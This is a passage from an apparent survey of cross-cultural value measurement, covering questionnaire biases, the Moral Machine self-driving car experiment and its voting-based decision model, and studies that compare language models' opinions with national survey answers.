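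To test this, the researchers also had the students rate Schwartz's ten values. The countries differed on four of the values and on 13 of the 30 categories. All 13 differences remained after they controlled for the four values. For example, Japanese students gave security more relative importance than Canadian students did, yet only 4% of them mentioned financial security, compared with 13% of Canadians.

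This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the students rated each value only once. Suppose a difference between two countries comes entirely from one value, but half of the variation in its ratings within each country is error. Controlling for the ratings would then remove only half the difference. Ten quick ratings did not explain the students' answers, but a longer questionnaire might explain more.

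Open questions also have limits. A student who doesn't mention wealth may still want it. Only 31% of students mentioned it, but 57% thought the average student at their university would. As in Morris's study, surveying only students probably made the countries look more alike, which Tafarodi and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether the gaps correct themselves

A defender of questionnaires can reply that researchers found these gaps and filled several of them, and that a list critics can revise is much better than a fixed one. Hofstede adopted the factor that Bond's network had found, and Atari and colleagues split the fairness foundation after others had criticised it. Researchers also remove dimensions that do not hold up. Hofstede's model had grown to six dimensions before Beugelsdijk and Welzel reduced them to three.

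But researchers did not find these gaps through factor analysis alone. The IBM answers could not have revealed the Confucian factor, which appeared because Bond's network asked different people which values to include. Correcting a list therefore requires somebody to notice an omission and have the means to run another survey, so groups with few researchers may wait a long time. Even the Confucian factor became part of Hofstede's model only 18 years after the IBM surveys ended, and until then an AI system built on the original list would have had no measure of it.

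Adding new items would also not answer Tafarodi and colleagues' objection. If they are right, separate ratings don't show how a person's values fit together in one life, no matter how many items are rated.

Researchers could still test whether a list covers what people care about by asking an open question of people who had no part in writing it, including farmers and older people as well as students. Independent coders would then look for answers that fit no item. Tafarodi and colleagues' categories covered about 99% of the answers, but they had built the categories from those same answers, so this was not an independent test. If 300 randomly chosen people each gave one answer and every answer fitted an existing list, researchers could be 95% confident that the list missed no more than about 1% of that population's answers. In a large country, that 1% could still include the main concern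 of a whole minority.

Another test would be to have teams in several cultures write new items and add them to the list. If the new items formed no new factor and did not improve predictions of what people choose, the list would probably be complete enough for predicting choices in those populations. Pack's comparison of five questionnaires suggests that this standard is hard to meet, since none of them predicted much of what the others measured.

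## Checking value ratings against evidence from outside the questionnaire

Even a questionnaire with a complete list of values can mislead if people in different countries answer it differently. Tests of measurement invariance can miss an error that shifts every answer alike, so researchers also need a criterion, or outside evidence of what the scores should look like. They have used respondents' behaviour, national statistics and the judgement of people who know both of the cultures being compared.

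### Asking people who know both cultures

In *Validity Problems Comparing Values Across Cultures and Possible Solutions* (1997), the psychologists Kaiping Peng, Richard Nisbett and Nancy Wong compared ways of measuring values in China and the United States: ranking, rating, attitude statements and scenarios about concrete situations. They checked the results against the predictions of experts on the two cultures. Heine, Lehman and colleagues, including Peng, report in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002) that the scenario results agreed with the experts' predictions, while the ordinary value measures explained virtually none of the variation in those predictions.

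Scenarios may do better because they specify an act. A high-school student in Shanghai might take "doing her own thing" to mean wearing red shoes, and a New Yorker might take it to mean living alone for 30 years. Both can agree strongly that they do their own thing. If they are asked whether a daughter should turn down a job in another city because her parents want her nearby, they are judging the same decision.

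Some ratings contradicted common beliefs about the two cultures. Singaporean Chinese rated "choosing own goals" higher than Americans did and "humility" lower. The World Values Survey has produced similar results. The Wilson Quarterly's *Breaking the Chinese Mold* reports that 75% of Chinese respondents but only 61% of Americans called independence an important quality for children to learn, while 15% of Chinese and 32% of Americans stressed obedience.

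Peng and colleagues suggested two explanations. One is deprivation, which resembles Inglehart's hypothesis that people prioritize whatever is scarce. The other is that people in different countries judge themselves by different standards. Only the second makes the ratings wrong. If Singaporeans rate choosing their own goals highly because they have too few chances to do so, the rating is a correct report of a conceived value, and the experts may have been describing how people live. In that case, a designer who changed the rating to match the experts would remove something the respondents want.

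### The reference-group effect

Heine and colleagues studied the second explanation, which they call the reference-group effect. People judge themselves against those around them, so the same answer can mean different things in different groups. In one study they cite, 35-year-olds rated themselves no healthier than 80-year-olds did, presumably because each group had its own idea of good health.

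Suppose that people in country A spend an average of 10 hours a month helping relatives, and people in country B spend 4. They rate their own helpfulness from 1 to 7. Those who help as much as the people around them choose 4, and the rating rises or falls by one point for every two hours above or below that. Both countries then average 4, even though people in A help for six more hours a month. A person who helps less can also get a higher score than someone who helps more. Someone in B who helps for 6 hours chooses 5, while someone in A who helps for 8 hours chooses 3.

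People probably also have some standards that do not depend on their neighbours. If everyone in the example used a shared standard of 7 hours, Country A would average 5.5 and Country B 2.5. If the standard were instead weighted 80% to the local average and 20% to the shared 7 hours, the averages would be 4.3 and 3.7. Country A would still come first, but the gap would shrink from 3 points to 0.6. If a habit of agreeing then added 0.7 points to every answer in B, Country B would come first.

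### Canadians and Japanese

Heine and colleagues tested the effect on individualism and collectivism. Psychologists commonly assume that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires had not confirmed this. Heine and colleagues reviewed 76 published comparisons, of which 42 went in the expected direction and 34 in the opposite one, no better than chance. Oyserman et al. (2002) reviewed studies worldwide and found Japanese and Koreans no more collectivist than Americans.

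Heine and colleagues used expert judgments as their criterion. They recruited 14 academics who specialised in Japan and had spent an average of 24 years there and 26 in North America. None was a psychologist. The academics judged whether each of 23 questionnaire items was more characteristic of Japanese or of North Americans. Some items concerned independence, such as enjoying being different from others, and the rest concerned interdependence, such as keeping harmony within one's group. On every item, most of the experts agreed with the common assumption that North Americans are more independent and Japanese more interdependent.

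Heine and colleagues then gave the items to 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Each person answered once in the ordinary way, once in comparison with most Japanese and once in comparison with most North Americans. A further analysis used earlier questionnaires from more than 1,700 people, most of them students, and compared groups within each country as well as the two countries with each other. The table shows the first group's average minus the second's. If the experts are right, the difference should be positive for independence and negative for interdependence.

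| Comparison | Lead on independence | Lead on interdependence | Difference between the leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadians over Japanese, ordinary wording | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Canadians over Japanese, each judged against the other country | 1.00 | −0.74 | 1.74 |
| Canadians over Japanese, each judged against their own country | 0.09 | 0.73 | −0.64 |
| European Canadians over Asian Canadians | 0.23 | −0.15 | 0.38 |
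| Japanese who had spent time in the West over those who had not | 0.24 | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| All Canadians over all Japanese in the earlier questionnaires | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The expected pattern was clearest when people compared themselves with people in the other country. This could reflect stereotypes, because a Canadian who believes Japanese people are conformist will call herself independent by comparison. The questionnaires in the last three rows avoid that problem because they did not mention any comparison. On these, groups within one country, who presumably share most of their standards, differed in the expected way. The two countries hardly differed once one lead is subtracted from the other.

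That subtraction also helps to rule out the explanation that Canadians simply agreed with more statements. A habit of agreeing could explain why they scored higher on both scales in the last row, but it would raise both leads equally, so it cannot explain why the difference between the leads is close to zero.

The results are open to doubt because the differences within countries were small, accounting for at most 4% of the variation in scores. Japanese people who choose to go abroad may also have been more independent before they left, in which case we could learn little about Japan and Canada from the gap within Japan.

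The psychologists Takano and Osaka draw the opposite conclusion from the same lack of difference. They think the ratings are right and Japan's reputation for collectivism is wrong. In their view, that reputation dates from the period between the Meiji Restoration of 1868 and the Second World War, when unusual circumstances pressed people to act together. If so, the experts may share the stereotype, and their agreement with one another is little evidence that they are right.

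In *Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, Thomas Talhelm blames the questions. Psychologists, mostly in North America and Europe, wrote items that equate collectivism with warmth, such as "I feel good when I cooperate with others." But close ties can make people suspicious. When participants read about a colleague who eagerly offers to help with an important project, 38% of the responses from China expressed wariness, compared with 16% from the United States. Items about duties to particular people work better. For example, people in collectivist cultures are more likely to agree that ageing parents should live with their children.

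Talhelm's explanation fits the behavioural evidence that Heine and colleagues discuss. In conformity experiments, Japanese participants do not go along with strangers unusually often, but a sample of Japanese participants who belonged to the same group showed the second-highest conformity of 133 samples. A general question about "others" does not separate strangers from members of one's own group. For an AI system that gives advice about family life, answers to a question about where an elderly father should live would be more useful than a collectivism score.

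### Response styles and their remedies

Response styles can also create or hide differences between countries. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) analysed how 5,162 high-school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States used 57 seven-point scales. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans did, and the Americans chose the extremes more often than any other group. Another common style is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content.

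This invented example shows how the two styles distort answers from people who hold the same values. It also shows the effect of centring, where researchers subtract each person's average from their answers, as they often do with Schwartz's values.

| Response style | Honesty | Wealth | Centred honesty | Centred wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Acquiescence (one point added to every answer) | 6 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
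| Extreme responding (twice as far from the midpoint) | 6 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Acquiescence makes a country seem to value everything more. Extreme responding raises the ratings of values that people already favour and lowers the ratings of the others. Centring corrects for acquiescence but not for extreme responding. The analyst could also divide each person's centred scores by their spread, which would make all three rows equal. But this would give the same scores to someone with strong convictions and someone who barely prefers honesty to wealth.

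Centring doesn't solve the reference-group effect either, because subtracting a person's average removes only an error that shifts all of their answers equally. In the Canadian and Japanese data, local standards seem to have lowered the Japanese scores on interdependence and raised those on independence.

Corrections can also lead to unexpected conclusions. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) reports that American answers show a strong halo bias, a tendency to describe oneself favourably on every trait. After this bias was corrected for, Japanese respondents scored as more conscientious, more extraverted and less agreeable than Americans. The last two results contradict a common stereotype of Japan. They may still be right, but someone who judged the correction by that stereotype would reject it.

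Forced choice avoids both response styles in the table, because honesty ranks above wealth in every row. In best-worst scaling, which Soutar (2021) presents as an alternative to rating scales, respondents see a few values at a time and pick the most and least important, which is simpler than ranking the full list. But the scores are ipsative, meaning that each value is scored relative to the respondent's other values, so they cannot show whether one country cares more about honesty than another. People in different countries may also have different ideas of what honesty demands, and forced choice does not correct for this.

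Anchoring vignettes address differences in the standards people use to rate themselves. Respondents rate both themselves and a fictional person, such as Maria, who helps her parents for 7 hours a month. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate their own helpfulness 4, but Ana rates Maria 3 and Ben rates her 5. The researcher can then rank Ana as more helpful than Maria and Ben as less helpful. The method assumes that Ana and Ben understand the description in the same way and judge Maria by the standard they apply to themselves. It also makes the questionnaire longer, and it is harder to use for abstract values, because a short description of how much Maria cares about freedom may mean different things in different countries.

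Heine and colleagues favour concrete answers, such as "at least twice a day" instead of "strongly agree". But a question about one act covers much less than a question about a value. Concrete answers can also be biased. *Culture, autobiographical memory, and behavioral frequency reports* found that Chinese and American students both used the range of answer options as a clue when they estimated how often they did things that others could not observe. For example, if the options run from "never" to "once a month", a respondent may infer that once a month is a lot.

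### From stated values to behaviour

Value ratings can also be checked against behaviour, though imperfectly, since people often fall short of values they sincerely hold. Even so, a weak link between ratings and behaviour limits how well a person's answers can predict her choices.

*Values and Behavior* (Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz, 2003) compared people's scores on the ten basic values with how often they performed acts that express each value, as reported by themselves and by others who knew them. Scores for stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviour. Those for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to it, and those for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only weakly.

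Psychologists often call a correlation of 0.1 small, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 large. If a value and a behaviour are both normally distributed, someone above average on the value will also be above average on the behaviour 53% of the time with a correlation of 0.1, 60% with 0.3 and 67% with 0.5. Chance alone would give 50%. Even with a large correlation, such predictions about individuals would be wrong about a third of the time.

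Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure explains some of the weak links. If a group expects everyone to help a sick colleague, people will help whether or not they value benevolence highly. An AI system that relied on benevolence ratings would therefore predict poorly who is most likely to help, even though the ratings would show that nearly everyone approves of helping.

The link between attitudes and behaviour may also differ between cultures. Heine and colleagues cite two studies in which East Asians' behaviour was less consistent with their attitudes than North Americans' was. A model trained to predict choices from American questionnaire answers could therefore make more mistakes in Japan, even if the questionnaire measured attitudes equally well in both countries.

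### People missing from the samples

Many of these comparisons rely on students, whose ratings differ from those of the general population. In Schwartz and Bardi's averages, students rated security 0.39 points lower and stimulation 0.35 points higher than the general samples did. The two sets of samples came from partly different nations, so being a student may not explain the whole gap. But a young person with few dependants has reason to care less about security than a parent or a pensioner does.

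*The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich et al., 2010) warns against generalising about humans from people in the rich Western societies it calls WEIRD, because they are often unusual. The review deliberately leaves out personal values, which researchers already expect to vary, though critics of value surveys sometimes use its argument. Its lesson for value research is to consider whether the people surveyed represent their country. A study that surveys students in 50 countries covers many cultures but mostly one stage of life, and usually people with more education than their neighbours.

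Online surveys leave out people who are offline, which can distort comparisons between countries as well as averages. Suppose that in each of two countries, people who are online rate the importance of tradition at 4 on average, and people who are offline rate it at 5. If 40% of people in the first country and 5% in the second are offline, the true averages are 4.4 and 4.05, but an online survey would give 4 for both. Giving more weight to older or poorer respondents helps only if older and poorer people who are online have similar values to those who are offline.

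### Where national scores hold up

Defenders of value surveys reply that some national scores match independent facts, as the World Values Survey's self-expression scores match measures of democracy. Hofstede's individualism scores correlate with whether a country's main language allows speakers to drop pronouns such as "I", and with whether people's satisfaction with life depends more on pleasant feelings or on meeting social norms. Heine and colleagues accept these correlations as evidence that Hofstede's rough order of countries is right, but they doubt that this is due to his method, since some of the items seem unrelated to individualism. For example, wanting training opportunities at work greatly lowers the individualism score.

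*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* challenges the effect itself. It compared national wealth with how people rated their own social and economic position in two international surveys. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, average ratings should be unrelated to national wealth, but people in richer countries rated themselves considerably higher. The paper concludes that researchers can take differences on rating scales at face value with more confidence.

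The result is evidence against local standards cancelling differences between countries completely, but it does not rule out a partial effect. If local averages made up 80% of people's standard in every country, as in the example of helping relatives, every gap would shrink to a fifth of its size, but the countries would keep their order and the correlation with national wealth would be unchanged. The scores could therefore still rank countries that differ greatly, but could not reliably rank two similar ones.

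People may also rely on local standards more for some questions than for others. Heine and colleagues note that ratings of self-esteem and well-being show clear differences between cultures, perhaps because people answer them by looking inward. Self-ratings of conscientiousness seem harder to compare. *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?* found that behavioural and demographic indicators of conscientiousness correlated strongly with each nation's reputation for it but not with people's ratings of themselves. Part of that correlation may be circular, since people could base a nation's reputation on the same visible facts.

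Even a national score that matches outside facts may be a poor guide to individuals, as in the earlier example of trust and petitions. In *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences*, Na, Grossmann and colleagues (2010) gave people ten measures of independent and interdependent orientation and tests of how they think. They found that differences between cultures and between social classes do not necessarily have counterparts among individuals within those groups.

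## The Moral Machine experiment

The comparison of China and the United States suggested that answers to questions about particular acts can match the views of experts on two cultures better than value ratings do. The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016, consists entirely of such questions. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and decide whom it should kill. They judge what a machine should do, so a designer does not have to work out what a high rating for benevolence would mean for a car.

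### The task

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Participants visit a website, where they see two pictures and answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In one picture the car stays on course and kills one group, and in the other it swerves and kills another group. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters such as a girl, an elderly man, a female doctor, a homeless person and a dog.

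The scenarios vary in nine attributes. Six describe the characters: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, whether the group is inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

Each session has 13 dilemmas, two focused on each of the six character attributes and one completely random. The site can generate about 26 million dilemmas, so a visitor almost never sees the same one twice. Like other forced-choice tasks, it avoids acquiescence and extreme responding.

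### How averaging isolates one attribute

For each attribute, Awad and colleagues calculated the average marginal component effect. This is the probability of sparing characters with the attribute minus the probability of sparing those with its opposite, averaged over everything else that varies. The effect for youth was 0.49. In a dilemma about age, one group is young and the other old, so the two probabilities add to 1. Visitors therefore spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%.

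This invented example of 400 age dilemmas shows why the other attributes have to vary at random.

| Group that survives if the car stays on course | Dilemmas | Young spared | Old spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The young | 200 | 155 | 45 |
| The old | 200 | 143 | 57 |
| Total | 400 | 298 (74.5%) | 102 (25.5%) |

Visitors here slightly prefer that the car stay on course. This preference helps the young in the first row and the old in the second, so it cancels out in the total, leaving an effect of 0.49 for youth. If staying on course had always saved the young, the effect would have been 0.55, because it would have included the preference for staying on course. In the same 400 answers, visitors spared the group that survives if the car stays on course 212 times and the other group 188 times, so the effect of staying on course is 0.06.

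The average does not show how many people hold a preference. An effect of 0.49 could mean that every visitor spares the young about three times in four, or that 49% of visitors always spare the young while the other 51% ignore age and spare them half the time by chance.

### Shared preferences and three clusters

The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare women, fit people and people of higher status, though less strongly. Nearly half a million visitors answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed a preference. For example, men and women both tended to spare women, but women did so more strongly.

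To compare countries, Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped countries with similar profiles. They found three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains East Asian countries such as Japan, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
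- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also strongly favoured women and fit people, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets. The clusters broadly match the groups on Inglehart and Welzel's map, and they also appeared among visitors who saw only the pictures, without the written descriptions.

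Awad and colleagues also found that the differences between countries correlate with national traits. People in individualistic countries had stronger preferences for sparing more lives and for sparing the young. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. Preferences for sparing high-status people were stronger in countries with more economic inequality, and preferences for sparing women were stronger where women had better health and survival prospects. The correlations are between about 0.3 and 0.5, which suggests that the differences are more than noise. Like other country-level correlations, they may not hold among individuals.

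The participants were self-selected. Most were men in their 20s or 30s who had been to college, and only 27% of those who gave their details were women. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the population on gender, age, income and education, the effects kept their direction and order, except for one very weak effect. Participants were probably also unusually interested in driverless cars, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

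Some national figures are also imprecise, because the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. If 101 people each complete one session, they judge only 202 dilemmas about age. If their country's true effect is 0.49, the estimate could easily fall between 0.37 and 0.61.

### Turning the choices into a decision procedure

A car cannot look up the public's answer to the dilemma it faces, because most possible dilemmas have never come up on the site. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed predicting the answer. They used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors, whom they treated as voters.

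They first learned a model of each voter. The model describes an outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls or whether pedestrians are crossing legally, and gives each feature a weight. An outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The probability that a voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(score of *x* − score of *z*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are equal the probability is 50%, and if *x* leads by one point it is 84%. The computer searches for the weights that make the voter's actual choices most likely.

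Noothigattu and colleagues then averaged the weights of all 1.3 million voters. In an emergency, the car would use these averages to score each available outcome and choose the one with the highest score. The researchers intended this only for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

They also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters at this last step. Any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support will accept the option with the highest average score. But the theorem applies to an imaginary electorate generated from the average model, and that electorate can disagree with the real voters. Suppose two voters each prefer outcome A by one point, and a third prefers B by three. A wins the vote two to one, but B leads by a third of a point in the average model.

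Such conflicts seem to be rare. The average model agreed with a simulated vote of the individual models in 98.2% of 3,000 tests with two options, and in 95.1% of tests with ten options. These figures measure agreement with the modelled voters, so they cannot show that the decisions are morally right or that the models describe the real voters well.

Each voter's model is based on only about 14 choices, too few to determine its 23 weights, so many different sets of weights would fit the same answers. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that this may be too little data for accurate individual models, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out when they average the models. They also point to a project on distributing donated food, in which many participants answered up to 100 questions and the models predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

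More data would not remove the other assumptions. Because the model adds up weighted features, saving two girls counts exactly twice as much as saving one, and crossing illegally counts equally against a child and an adult. The model also assumes that every voter's choices are equally random, so someone who follows a rigid rule gets larger weights, and more influence on the average, than someone who hesitates. Finally, every visitor to the site counts equally, so a country with 448,125 respondents would have about 4,400 times the influence of one with 101.

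### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine does not let participants choose to treat everyone equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this matters by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, one attribute at a time. Half had to say which group the car should save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine results. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally, and most did so on every question except whether to save more lives or fewer. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of those forced to pick a group saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

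In their published reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues object to the wording of the answer options. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. It would have been just as accurate to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had already run a second study in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 percentage points or more on half of the questions, although the participants also came from a different panel. Even so, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status.

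Awad and colleagues add that visitors could have ignored age by deciding on some other basis, such as always keeping the car on course. The size of the effect supports this point. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. If 80% of the Moral Machine's visitors had ignored age, the effect could not have exceeded 0.20, even if everyone else had always spared the young. The actual effect was 0.49. So either the two groups differ a lot, or many people who favour equality as a rule abandon it when choosing between a child and an old man in front of a car.

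After their session, 585,531 visitors to the site used sliders to state how much each attribute should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most still favoured the young, which suggests that the lack of an equal-treatment option in the earlier choices does not explain that preference. However, each slider started near the position implied by the visitor's earlier choices, which may have encouraged people to stay consistent.

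Visitors' slider settings clearly differed from their choices on one attribute, social status. Visitors tended to save people of higher status, but their most common slider setting was equal treatment. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices reveal an implicit bias and that people would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it. This is a serious problem for the voting procedure, which learns only from the choices. It would favor executives over homeless people because of a preference that many of the same visitors rejected when asked directly.

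### Single cases and general rules

Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that the site's question is the wrong one. A visitor decides what should happen in one crash, but an algorithm is a policy that applies to every crash. Someone might save a baby over an elderly person once without wanting every car to do the same. Jaques imagines a supermarket car park where children run about safely while cars swerve into the elderly, who would effectively lose access to public places. Similarly, a rule against sparing people who cross illegally would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking.

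The car park is an exaggeration, since these rules would apply only when a car could not avoid killing someone. But setting a policy still differs from deciding a single case, even if such crashes are rare. Suppose that 100 crashes force a choice between one young and one old person who are otherwise alike. Choosing at random would kill about 50 old people, and choosing in proportion to the visitors' answers would kill about 75. Always sparing the person with the higher score would kill all 100, although visitors chose to spare the old person a quarter of the time.

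Bigman and Gray asked people about policies directly, but this answers only part of the objection. In their second study, 53.1% still wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over people who break it, and they may not have considered how that rule would affect a city. Jaques would have people compare the patterns of advantage and disadvantage that each rule creates. They might then prefer guardrails and better crossings, which are not options in the Moral Machine.

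### Informing policy or setting it

Germany's Ethics Commission, appointed by the transport minister, had already rejected some of these preferences in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), published more than a year before the Moral Machine results. According to the law firm Hunton, the report prohibits classifying people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition in unavoidable accidents. It puts human life above animal life, as the visitors did, and leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. The ban on using personal features does not depend on public preferences, so a larger or more representative survey could not overturn it.

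Awad and colleagues write that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy" and that their data do not settle what that policy should be. They argue that these preferences still matter because people may refuse to buy or tolerate self-driving cars whose decisions offend them. If policymakers give children no special status, for example, they will have to explain why and be ready for a backlash when a car kills a child.

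Critics doubt that the project stops at informing policy. *The Immoral Machine* (2019) attacks the idea of finding out the public's moral preferences and programming cars to match. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Awad described the experiment's purpose as purely descriptive, yet he and two co-authors also helped write the voting proposal. That proposal goes beyond description, since Noothigattu and colleagues say they want to use the data to automate decisions as well as to understand people. But they regard the proposal as a proof of concept, and they question whether gender and profession should count at all.

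### Using the data to test language models

Recent studies use the experiment to test AI language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models 10,000 dilemmas, calculates their nine effects and measures how far these are from the human averages. By this measure, a model that matches people on eight attributes but ignores social status counts as less aligned than one that also favours the rich. Yet most visitors seemed to want equal treatment when they used the sliders.

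*SimBench* (2025) avoids this problem because it tests whether models can predict how people in different countries answer, and a model can predict a bias correctly without acting on it. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trains models on different moral preferences and compares their judgments about self-driving cars with people's. Its questions, taken from an earlier survey, include how such cars should be programmed, which is closer to the policy question Jaques wants asked.

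*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) applies the national results to robots controlled by language models. It replaces the fatal crashes with high-stakes dilemmas in which nobody dies, and takes these scores from the Moral Machine's website as the strength of each country's preferences:

| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
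| More people over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The website sets the weakest of 117 countries to 0 and the strongest to 1, so a score of 0 does not mean that a country has no preference. If the effects for saving more people ran from 0.40 to 0.60, the country with an effect of 0.40 would score 0, although its people would still save the larger group 70% of the time. Japan's score of 0.00 therefore means only that its preference for saving more people was the weakest of the 117. A designer who read it as no preference would build a robot for Japan that did not take into account how many people it helped.

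## Comparing language models with national survey answers

Researchers also give language models ordinary value surveys and compare the models' answers with those of people in each country. A designer could use the results to find out whose answers a model's answers resemble. But a model can answer like a country's people without sharing their values, and even if it did share them, this wouldn't show that it should.

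### How similarity is scored

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) established the method for these tests. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and 2,203 from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each answer and compared it with the proportion of people in each country who chose that answer.

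The similarity between a model and a country on one question is 1 − *D*, where *D* is the Jensen-Shannon distance:

*D* = √(½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*))

For each answer, *p* is the model's probability, *q* is the proportion of people who chose it, and *m* is the average of the two. With base-2 logarithms, *D* ranges from 0, when the two sets of numbers are identical, to 1, when the model assigns zero probability to every answer that people chose. The overall score is the average similarity across all questions.

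One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If we assume for simplicity that everyone else chose democracy, the model and the Americans average 21.28% for a strong economy and 78.72% for democracy. The model's sum is 0.0135 × log₂(0.0135/0.2128) + 0.9865 × log₂(0.9865/0.7872) = 0.267, and the same calculation for the Americans gives 0.145. The average of the two sums is 0.206. Its square root, *D*, is 0.454, so the similarity is 0.55.

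The model is much closer to the Americans than to the Russians, to whom its similarity is only 0.22. But the similarity between Americans and Russians is 0.63, which is higher than that between the Americans and the model, so a model can be far even from the country it matches best.

The score also depends on how widely a model spreads its probabilities. If 60% of a country's people answer yes to a question, a model that always answers yes scores 0.51. A model that gives yes and no equal probabilities scores 0.91, although it does not favour the majority's answer.

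### Early models and Western answers

By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues think this is probably because the model was trained mostly on English text and on feedback from North Americans. Even when the researchers asked the questions in Russian, the model's answers were closer to those of Americans than to those of Russians.

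Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond moved its answers towards that country's, but sometimes much too far. About 31% of Russians, and about as many Americans, say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would respond. It gave "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians chose, a probability of 0.5%.

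In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared the survey answers of OpenAI's GPT with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The more a nation's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance. The closest matches were the United States and Uruguay. But GPT was also an outlier compared with all the human populations, so describing it as Western was only partly right.

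In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) found that five GPT models, up to GPT-4o, gave answers resembling those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They also tested cultural prompting, which means telling the model to answer as an average person from a particular country. This improved the match for 71–81% of countries and territories, but not for the rest.

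### What tests of newer models show

Newer models are much better at describing how countries differ. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) still found that models placed all countries close together, near the middle of the scales. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate the distribution of people's answers to the ten items behind Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. They compared the resulting positions with survey results for 40 countries and found far less of this clustering.

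When the question mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' positions were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from each country's latest position on the study's version of the map. Placing every country at the centre would have given a smaller average error of 0.40 units. Naming the country reduced the models' average error to between 0.15 and 0.24. The error was smallest for Iran (0.09) and largest for Thailand (0.40), and four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia. Three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression.

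The models were worse at describing change. When the question gave no year, their estimates best matched surveys conducted, on average, 4.5 to 7 years before each country's latest one. Since the latest surveys are several years old, such an estimate may describe a country as it was a decade ago. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced a median of 45% to 68% of the movement. In six others that had reversed direction, the models reproduced the reversal in 4 of 24 cases.

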